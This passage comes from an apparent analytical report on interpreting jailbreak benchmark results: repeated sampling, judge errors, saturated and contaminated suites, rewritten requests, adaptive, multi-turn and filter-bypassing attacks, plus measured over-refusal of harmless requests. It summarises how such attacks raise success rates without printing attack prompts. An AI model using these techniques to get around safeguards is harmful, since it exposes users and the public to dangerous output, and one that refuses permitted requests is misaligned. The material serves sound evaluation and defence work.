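| Informal manual review | Not done | About 42% |

The zeros and the 50% are consistent. No failures in 50 trials is compatible with a rate of up to 5.8% per response, and if all the requests were equally difficult, a rate of 0.7% would break about half of them within 100 responses. The 100% under keyword matching is much less meaningful, because it shows only that each request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual review relied on one author's subjective judgement, but it broadly agreed with the language-model judge.

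More attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, it will flag at least one of 50 responses to the same request about 39.5% of the time, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report single-trial attacks separately from many-trial attacks, and to check the successes of many-trial attacks by hand. Random misses matter less with more attempts. If three attempts at a request succeed, a judge that misses 30% of successes would miss all three only 2.7% of the time. False alarms are therefore the greater concern in an attack paper with hundreds of attempts per request, and misses in a vendor's test with one.

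The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On Vicuna, with the language-model judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and fictional scenarios on 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave fictional scenarios five responses per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. The success rate rose to 66% for fictional scenarios and fell to 16% for rewriting. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because rewriting had fewer starting points as well as fewer responses. They also didn't repeat the whole study to see how much the rates vary by chance.

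A higher success rate after 100 attempts can overstate the risk in practice. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider could notice and block someone who sends many nearly identical messages. That protection doesn't exist for an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. A vendor that relies on such blocking should test it.

### When some requests are harder than others

The formula for repeated attempts uses a single value of p, but some requests are much easier to break than others. An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much this variation matters. The earlier study that allowed 392 tries per request had reported that changing a model's decoding settings, which control how it picks each word, made it much easier to jailbreak.

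Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B and 13B with 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Most of the models' apparent weakness came from combining more varied responses with many attempts.

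As a simplified example, suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while at a higher temperature every request succeeds 20% of the time. A test with one response per request gives 20% at both temperatures. With 49 responses per request, the rate is still 20% at the low temperature but almost 100% at the higher one. The change was less extreme in the real experiment, where many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try and others went from almost no chance to a small one.

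Repeating a plain request can therefore succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests whose harmfulness they had questioned and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B. They drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks, in which the best attack reached 88% on this model, though with a different judge. Because the harmfulness of the requests is in doubt and few products use such a high temperature, the 83% is weak evidence about real misuse. But a tester who allows an attack 50 attempts should also report the success rate when the unmodified requests get 50 attempts each.

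The simple formula assumes that all requests are equally difficult, so it gives the highest possible result for a given average success rate. The table compares this result with the result for a hypothetical suite in which most requests are almost impossible to break and a few are easy. In both cases, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| Attempts per request | All requests equally difficult | Very unequal requests |
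|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 90 | 60% | 21% |
| 400 | 98% | 31% |

The second column of results assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this kind of model to predict the results of large tests from smaller ones. If the parameters are a and b, the share of requests broken within K attempts is approximately

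$$\mathrm{ASR}(K)\approx1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}K^{-a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under the simple formula, the share of unbroken requests shrinks exponentially. Here it shrinks much more slowly, at a speed that depends on a. Suppose that an attack has broken 20% of the requests after 100 attempts each. After 1,000 attempts, the model predicts 36% if a is 0.1 and 68% if a is 0.4.

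This also explains why one attack can overtake another as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini on HarmBench, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes small random changes to the text was weaker than a competing attack after one attempt but stronger by 15 attempts. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000, their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The fitted parameters apply only to the tested combination of requests, attack, model and judge.

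More attempts can raise or lower the reported rate, depending on what the tester counts. A tester can count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, or only if every attempt does, a rule considered in *The Great Pretender* (2026). If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, ten attempts will almost certainly include a success, but all ten will succeed only 35% of the time. The second rule measures how reliably an attack works, but the first is a better fit for an attacker who needs only one answer. A vendor that used the second rule could lower its reported rate by making more attempts.

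A vendor with no successes can't use Feng and colleagues' method to predict the success rate after more attempts, because fitting the parameter a requires some successes, as does estimating the correlation between repeated runs. The vendor could put an upper bound for one attempt into the simple formula as a worst case, but the result soon becomes too high to be useful. If none of 520 requests succeeds, the bound is 0.57%, which would allow up to 44% of requests to break within 100 attempts. The vendor would have to make the 100 attempts to support a lower figure.

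## Whether old public suites still separate systems

AdvBench has been public since 2023 and HarmBench since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to study the requests. Critics who call these suites worn out may mean any of three things:

- saturation, where the leading systems all score so near the limit that the suite no longer separates them
- contamination, where a developer has trained its system on the published requests or on close copies of them
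- wording cues, where the requests announce their harmful purpose so openly that a system can refuse them by recognising a few words.

If all the systems have really improved, a saturated suite can give an accurate low rate for each of them, but it can no longer rank them. Contamination and wording cues are worse for the reader, because the rate is accurate for the published requests but too low for other requests with the same purpose.

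### Saturation in Stanford's scores

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard tests many models on the same suites with the same procedure. Its launch post, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), cites a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024. Safety evaluations therefore rely heavily on a few old suites.

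The Future of Life Institute collected these HELM scores in November 2025. A score of 1 is best.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
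| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, hardly separated these models, since five of the six scored 0.97 or higher. HarmBench separated them widely, but a successor to GPT-5 could score at most 0.02 higher. Of HELM's 400 HarmBench requests, 100 are for copyrighted text, so part of the spread may reflect different policies on copyright rather than safeguards against serious harm.

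The Rasch model, which the AIMS catalogue page for HarmBench fits to the HELM results, helps explain what happens near the limit. It gives each system a level of safety, θ, and each request a difficulty, z. The probability of a safe answer is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

Under this model, the information one answer gives about θ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. For a system that answers safely 98% of the time, each answer gives about a thirteenth of the maximum. If all 400 requests were equally difficult, they would give about as much information about GPT-5 as 31 requests that it refused half the time. They would give far more about Grok 4, so a suite that is saturated for one vendor can still be useful for another.

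AIMS also covers a later HELM release with 81 models and marks HarmBench as saturated. It gives the other three suites in the table the same label (Stanford AIMS Lab, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*). The label fits HarmBench less well than SimpleSafetyTests. Only one of the 81 models received the same verdict on all 400 HarmBench requests, and newer results still vary widely. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) sent the 200 standard HarmBench requests unaltered to ten models. The ASR was 0.5% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4% for GLM 5.1, 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. In 2026, plain HarmBench requests could still identify weak refusal training, but they were of little use for ranking the best systems.

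The Grok result is also a useful check on xAI's own card, which reports 0.00 for plain requests. A customer who had read only the card would hardly have expected 36%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the requests and the system prompt were different, and the judges may have been too.

A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

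### Training on the published requests

Researchers openly train models on these suites. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model on data built from HarmBench to treat a disguised request like the plain one. The team then measured jailbreaks on two other suites and checked for excessive refusals. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests for training and a different 100 for testing. Both sets came from the same suite and had the same format, so a low attack success rate on the test set is weak evidence about requests written by other people.

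Training a model on HarmBench is fine and may make it safer in general, but it is misleading to later report the model's HarmBench score as if the requests were new to it.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model was trained on a suite's prompts, because developers keep their training data private, as *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) points out. Testing only with requests written after the model's stated training cutoff doesn't rule this out, since the developer may have kept training on newer material. Developers can search their own data. *HARC* (2026), which describes a safety-training method, reports that such a search found one of its training sets overlapped with the test suites in topic but not in exact prompts. A search for exact matches can still miss close paraphrases.

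*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of tools that detect attacks on language models, acknowledges that public prompt-injection datasets almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of every modern detector. But a chatbot doesn't learn to refuse the AdvBench requests just by reading them on a web page. It could learn this if the developer used them as examples in safety training, or if the page also showed another model's refusals.

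Outside researchers usually compare results on published prompts with results on new ones. Young (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, testing ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen messages for a chatbot, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

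About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will classify harmless prompts correctly. Young's published totals allow a rough estimate of how the guardrails did on harmful prompts alone.

| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
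| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point drop came almost entirely from the harmless prompts, and the model missed most of the harmful ones in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real, but they don't prove contamination, as Young acknowledges. The public prompts mostly state their purpose openly, while the new ones place it in a business or research setting, so the new prompts may simply be harder.

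*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One detector scored a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on the 200 JailbreakBench requests, half of which are harmful. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful requests have no attack added, so a detector built to recognise attacks might let them through even if it had memorised nothing.

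A better design would split one suite at random before publication, so that the public and hidden parts were equally difficult. It would also include a system known to be contaminated, to show how large a gap to expect. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, comes close. The team released 30% of its cases and built two systems to exploit them. Both systems were nearly perfect on the released cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

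### Requests that give themselves away

Golchin and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, argue that AdvBench and HarmBench mostly measure models' reactions to alarming words. Few people planning a crime would describe it in the openly incriminating terms these suites use. To test this, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests in milder language while keeping the harmful aim, and compared ten models' responses to both versions.

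| Suite | Requests tested | Average ASR, original | Average ASR, rewritten | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% | 0.2 |
| HarmBench, standard | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% | −0.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% | 0.4 |

The last column, calculated from the rates for individual models, compares how the models rank on the original and rewritten requests. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied for the lowest ASR on the original requests (0.5%) but had the highest on the rewritten ones (89%). Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 8.5% to 70.5%, which tied for the lowest ASR on the rewritten requests. A buyer who relied on the original scores would have learned almost nothing about which model would better resist the rewritten requests.

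These correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten models. Most rates on the rewritten suites also lie between 70% and 96%, so they are bunched near the top of the scale and leave little room to separate models, as the original suites' rates do near the bottom.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording either. The rewriting often moved a request into an invented setting, and fictional framing is itself a known type of jailbreak. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses. The comparison was conservative in one respect, since a response to a rewritten request had to be both unsafe and usable in the real world to count as a success, while a response to an original request only had to be unsafe. Measuring how much of the increase comes from wording would require testing milder language in the original setting and the original language in an invented one.

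Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' internal tests and safety training probably depend on the same cues, because the rewriting worked on every model. That is plausible, but they had no access to the internal tests.

Golchin and Wetter's count of near-duplicates requires fewer assumptions. Over 45% of AdvBench requests are near-duplicates of another at a threshold of 0.95 on an automated similarity measure. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Keeping one request from each group of near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. If each group counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate after a run with no successful attacks rises from 0.57% to 1.4%.

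### Replacing and hiding the requests

Replacing saturated requests with harder ones is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that writing and checking new tasks takes so much time and money that it is hard to update benchmarks as fast as new models appear. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, has already built and retired one such replacement, its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard. Ten full-time red-team members wrote 1,000 prompts for it, more than 90% of them without targeting a particular model. Scale ranked models by the number of seriously harmful responses until it retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

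The team had practiced on several models beforehand, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale warned that these models might have seen some of the team's past attacks in their training data. Hidden prompts carry a similar risk, because any prompt sent to a commercial model reaches the developer's servers.

Scale AI's FORTRESS covers weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. It has about 1,010 adversarial prompts from experts. Scale has published 500 of them and kept the rest private. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, and three language models vote on the answers. The risk score is the average percentage of questions answered "yes", so a score of 10 doesn't mean 10% of attacks succeeded. Scores on the leaderboard run from 8.24 to 74.39, a much wider spread than on SimpleSafetyTests. The best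 systems are again hard to tell apart, with six entries between 12.40 and 13.72 sharing third place. The leaderboard uses both public and private prompts, and separate scores for each would let readers look for signs of contamination.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a general safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark has a practice set of prompts for developers and a hidden set for the official test, which gives each system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. The two sets together have more than 24,000 prompts per language.

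A companion test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), measures how models respond under attack. Eight open-weight models received 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first as written and then transformed by known single-message jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because both rates come from the same requests and the same judges, the difference of 7.57 percentage points is easier to interpret than either rate alone. MLCommons withholds the attacks and the transformed prompts on the grounds that developers could train against them and attackers could use them. Auditors and trusted researchers can ask for controlled access.

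Outsiders can't check requests that are kept secret. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the requests in an earlier study to show that some were harmless. Maple and colleagues disclose a related weakness in their automated judges, which tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. The error rate was still above their target, so they don't publish results for individual models by type of harm.

A hidden suite can also become less informative if developers can run it as often as they like. They could test many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, without ever seeing the suite's requests. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 benchmarks and lists this among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. McGregor and colleagues estimate that restricting evaluation on demand makes this failure 70% less likely, though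 the figure is their expert judgement, not a measurement. They don't want every benchmark to be private, because researchers make faster progress with data they can download. A suite that people use to decide whether a product is safe enough needs more protection.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Hiding the requests doesn't help detect a system that refuses too much, since its ASR would be low on a hidden suite too. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". An ASR therefore needs an accompanying over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

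The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones, or a crude filter will pass both tests. FORTRESS pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a question about the history of a crime instead of a request to plan one. Four of its results follow.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
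| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks slightly safer than OpenAI's o3 by risk score alone, although their margins of error overlap. But Claude refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. A hospital or a chemistry department might prefer o3 for that reason, while a company that runs a children's chatbot might not mind the refusals.

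Over-refusal can make a system appear safer when attacked than when not. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the transformed prompts. Maple and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained some systems to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. Applying the same transformations to harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

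Many vendors could easily report an over-refusal rate, because measuring it takes only one response per request and no attack. XSTest, the standard suite, contains 450 prompts, a mix of harmless ones that sound dangerous and similar ones that are unsafe. It also has a saturation problem, since the six models in the HELM table scored between 0.95 and 0.99. Beyer and colleagues add that XSTest is small and repetitive, and that larger alternatives either have too few difficult prompts or include ambiguous ones, which a careful system might be right to refuse.

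### What old suites can still do

Contamination and wording cues both lower the ASR, so neither can explain a high rate on an old public suite. If a system complies with a third of the plain HarmBench requests, even though its developer could have trained on them and their wording makes their purpose obvious, it has a serious weakness. The developer can still object that the judge was wrong or that the requests were harmless, but anyone can check this because the requests are public.

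*EvalSafetyGap* similarly allows that saturated benchmarks in general may still work as a coarse filter after they can no longer rank the top models. A company choosing among a dozen open-weight models could use AdvBench to rule out the worst in an afternoon, then spend its money on attacking the rest.

Developers can also use an old suite to catch regressions, where a change to the system accidentally weakens its safeguards. Sending 520 plain requests to each new version costs very little. If last week's version refused them all and this week's answers six, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the developer can read the six responses the same day. A result that stays at zero is less reassuring if the developer has trained on these requests.

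Public suites also let outsiders compare systems on the same tests. Beyer and colleagues observe that even well-funded laboratories with large internal test sets still use public ones to compare their results with academic work. A vendor's hidden internal suite may be a harder test, but nobody else can run it on a competitor's product.

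## Whether the attacks tested resemble real ones

An attack success rate describes only the attacks the vendor tried, even if the vendor wrote new harmful requests, kept them secret and checked its judge against human ratings. Someone who wants a forbidden answer may use a different attack, keep going after a refusal, or reach the same model through another product. The threat model describes who attacks and with what access and effort, and readers should be able to tell from it which of these cases a test covers. A vendor that publishes only an attack success rate has still chosen the attacks, the number of messages and the settings.

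| Part of the threat model | Narrow choice | Usual effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Static attacks, fixed before the tester sees the system | Lowers it |
| Length of the exchange | One message | Lowers it for most models, but not all |
| Access | The attacker sees only the finished text | Lowers it |
| Budget | Few attempts | Lowers it, by an amount that depends on the attack |
| Configuration | The model alone, without the product's filters | Raises it |
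| Configuration | Only the most protective settings | Lowers it |

### Attacks fixed in advance

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, in tests that used fixed attack prompts or generic automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, adapted it to that defence and refined it using the results. Their success rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

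One of the defences, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but the adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting. Against a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain these results.

These rates don't estimate what a typical attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Most of the defences were research methods rather than complete commercial products. But the study shows that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate under static attacks can fail almost completely under adaptive ones.

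The gap can also be much smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. The adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. To save money, the team ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model and picked cases that were vulnerable, so the rates may not hold for other cases. Because the gap varies this much, a reader can't calculate an adaptive rate by multiplying a static one by a standard factor.

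Static tests also lose value as the attacks become well known. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard rather than copying them because they expected developers to have already patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. A vendor that replays a public archive of jailbreaks may mainly be testing whether it has patched them. Results also depend on the settings used for a known attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an attack's most successful settings still failed on requests where other settings succeeded.

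### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the model's weights, those who see the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the finished text. Text-only access is a realistic assumption for a chatbot on a website but too narrow for an open-weight model. Developers who use a model through an API often have more control than chatbot users, since they may be able to write the system prompt or supply earlier turns of the conversation.

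More access to a model can't make a well-chosen attack weaker, because the attacker can ignore the extra information, but it doesn't always help much. Against one jailbreak defence, an attack that used the model's weights succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for one that needed only feedback on its attempts. Nasr and colleagues consider current weight-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that need only feedback.

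Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. One defence against prompt injection relied on a hidden check. An automated attack on it succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret may therefore give a vendor some protection, but in this case most attacks still succeeded.

### One message or a conversation

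*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 Scale AI study by Li, Han and colleagues, found that people conversing with a model succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates. More recently, *MultiBreak* compared single messages with conversations that pursued the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. However, the single messages were generated by a different method, so the length of the exchange may not account for the whole difference.

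Cisco's May 2026 study, by Conley and Chang, covers more commercial systems, with 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in total. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Cisco ran 6,986 of these attacks in 1,456 conversations across the 15 models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
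|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Five Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% | All rose |
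| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The remaining two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%.

GPT-5.4 failed 2.74% of the time in the single-turn test and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the time, but GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as Claude in the multi-turn test. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn test and much worse in the multi-turn test. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would probably consider the first two models equally safe and prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite.

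An attacker who can send several messages can stop after one, so any goal that a single message can achieve is also achievable when a conversation is allowed. Yet Amazon's Nova models had lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. The drop must come from differences between the tests, such as different goals or the omission of successful single-turn attacks from the multi-turn test. Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but a buyer should give more weight to the 34% of single messages that succeeded against it.

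### How precise Cisco's rates are

The 1,456 conversations come to about 97 per model, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each. Cisco's margins of error treat every attack as an independent trial, which gives about 466 trials per model. Attacks in the same conversation are probably related, so the true number of independent trials is between 97 and 466. For GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate of 24.68%, the 95% margin is about 4 points either way with 466 trials and about 9 with 97. For a model with a rate near 50%, the margin with 97 trials is about 10 points.

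Even with the wider margins, Gemini's rise of 55 points and GPT-5.4's rise of 22 are far too big to be sampling error. Claude Opus 4.5 also rose by more than chance would explain. Its single-turn rate was about 2%, and the Wilson interval for its multi-turn rate, based on 97 trials, is 6% to 19%.

Rankings among the better models are much less reliable. Eight models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, and if each conversation counts as one trial, even the difference between the best and worst of them could be due to chance. Results for individual kinds of harm are less reliable still, because most are based on five attacks per model. Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat those percentages as precise.

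Cisco's multi-turn ASR is also the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations with at least one success. GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to about 115 successes in 97 conversations. Those successes could all have come from about a quarter of the conversations, or every conversation could have had at least one. The report doesn't give the distribution, so a reader can't tell how often a persistent attacker would eventually get an answer.

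### Cisco's interests and its judge

Cisco sells AI security products and promotes them in its blog post about this study, where it concludes that protection has to come from outside the model and says the findings can inform its product Cisco AI Defense. Cisco's team also chose some of the prompts because they had high success rates, so the absolute rates are higher than an ordinary mix of harmful requests would produce.

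Cisco's commercial interest doesn't explain the differences between models, because all of them faced the same tests. Cisco also published the results that least fit its message, including the falls recorded for all three Nova models. The report's title says that frontier models "collapse" under repeated pressure, which is fair for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok without reasoning, but exaggerated for a Claude model that resisted nearly nine attacks in ten.

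A more serious problem is that nobody outside Cisco can assess the judge, because the report takes its success labels from Cisco's existing data and gives no error rates. Cisco's attack goals also differ from the vendors' and include profanity and specialised advice, which some developers may allow. Cisco's figure of 24.68% for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's own lower rates are wrong.

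The lowest score in the study, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% in the multi-turn test, limits how much false alarms can explain. Suppose that score consisted entirely of false alarms, and that the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers from every model at about the same rate. False alarms could then account for at most about 8 points of any model's ASR, or perhaps 15 after allowing for sampling error. That is too little to explain the results for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4. It could explain most of Claude's rise, because subtracting false alarms at Nova's rate would leave Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5%. This argument would be weaker if the judge made more mistakes with some models than with others.

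The attacks in the two tests also appear to have had different goals. Cisco breaks the single-turn results down by content such as hate speech and profanity, and the multi-turn results by categories such as murder and forest exploitation. The difference between the single-turn and multi-turn success rates therefore combines the effect of conversation with the effect of different goals. Running both kinds of attack on the same goals, with the same judge, would separate the two effects.

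### How long the attacker may search

Multi-turn testing is only one choice of threat model, and the results depend heavily on its details. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench goals. They first ran each attack with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions, then limited every attack to 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5.

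| Attack | Original budget and judge | Small budget | Three judges agree | Small budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| B | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| C | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| D | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| E | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The reported multi-turn ASR for one model on one set of goals can thus range from 7.6% to 81.1%. Attack A ranked first with its original settings but third under the strictest conditions, while attack E rose from last to second. The smaller budget cut the rates for A, C and D by at least 20 percentage points and made almost no difference to E. Requiring three judges to agree probably misses some real successes, so the last two columns may understate the danger.

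A vendor can't solve this problem by testing against all the published attacks, because an attacker could combine parts of them into a new one. Zhang and colleagues did this with two of the five attacks, and the result did better than both on 19 of 21 models.

Cisco's own data give less reason to worry about the choice of attack. Conley and Chang grouped their multi-turn attacks into five families, whose average success rates across all 15 models ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each family, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points. A different mix of these five families would probably still have separated Grok without reasoning from the Claude models. Cisco recommends that developers publish a rate for each family with every new model, which would let readers recalculate the average for the attacks that concern them.

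### Which version of the product

According to Cisco's report, Grok 4.1 Fast was less vulnerable with reasoning on than with it off. The attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% in the multi-turn test and from 34.15% to 23.98% in the single-turn test. The multi-turn difference is 45 points, with a cautious margin of error of about 12. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* correctly reported that reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn rate, while Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly wrote that it made Grok much more vulnerable.

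xAI's card for the earlier Grok 4 Fast gives little hint that reasoning could matter so much. But xAI tested with a safety system prompt, and Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product may have. A customer who builds on the model would need to know which set-up is closer to their own, and whether reasoning will be on. Vendors should therefore state the exact model version, the reasoning mode, the system prompt and the filters next to every rate.

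Leaving out the filters, as OpenAI did in its jailbreak tests of Astra, usually overstates the risk to users of the full product. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten jailbreak methods against models with and without filters, using 417 harmful requests. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. One automated attack succeeded on 98% of requests against Mistral 7B, a small open model, without a filter. Llama Guard, which screened both prompts and answers, let only 13% of these cases through, so the attack's success rate with that filter in place could have been at most 13%. With OpenAI's moderation filter, the limit was 37%.

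Xin and colleagues found that the filters could treat harmless messages better, but the larger problem is that these attacks targeted the model and didn't adapt to the filter. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive prompt injections succeeded over 90% of the time against three of four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. Their attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary user wouldn't see. The two studies used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that filters help most against people who reuse known attacks. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

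### When a narrow test is enough

Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing claim of robustness requires testing with strong adaptive attacks. They are right if the claim is that a system will withstand determined attackers, but not every test has to support that claim.

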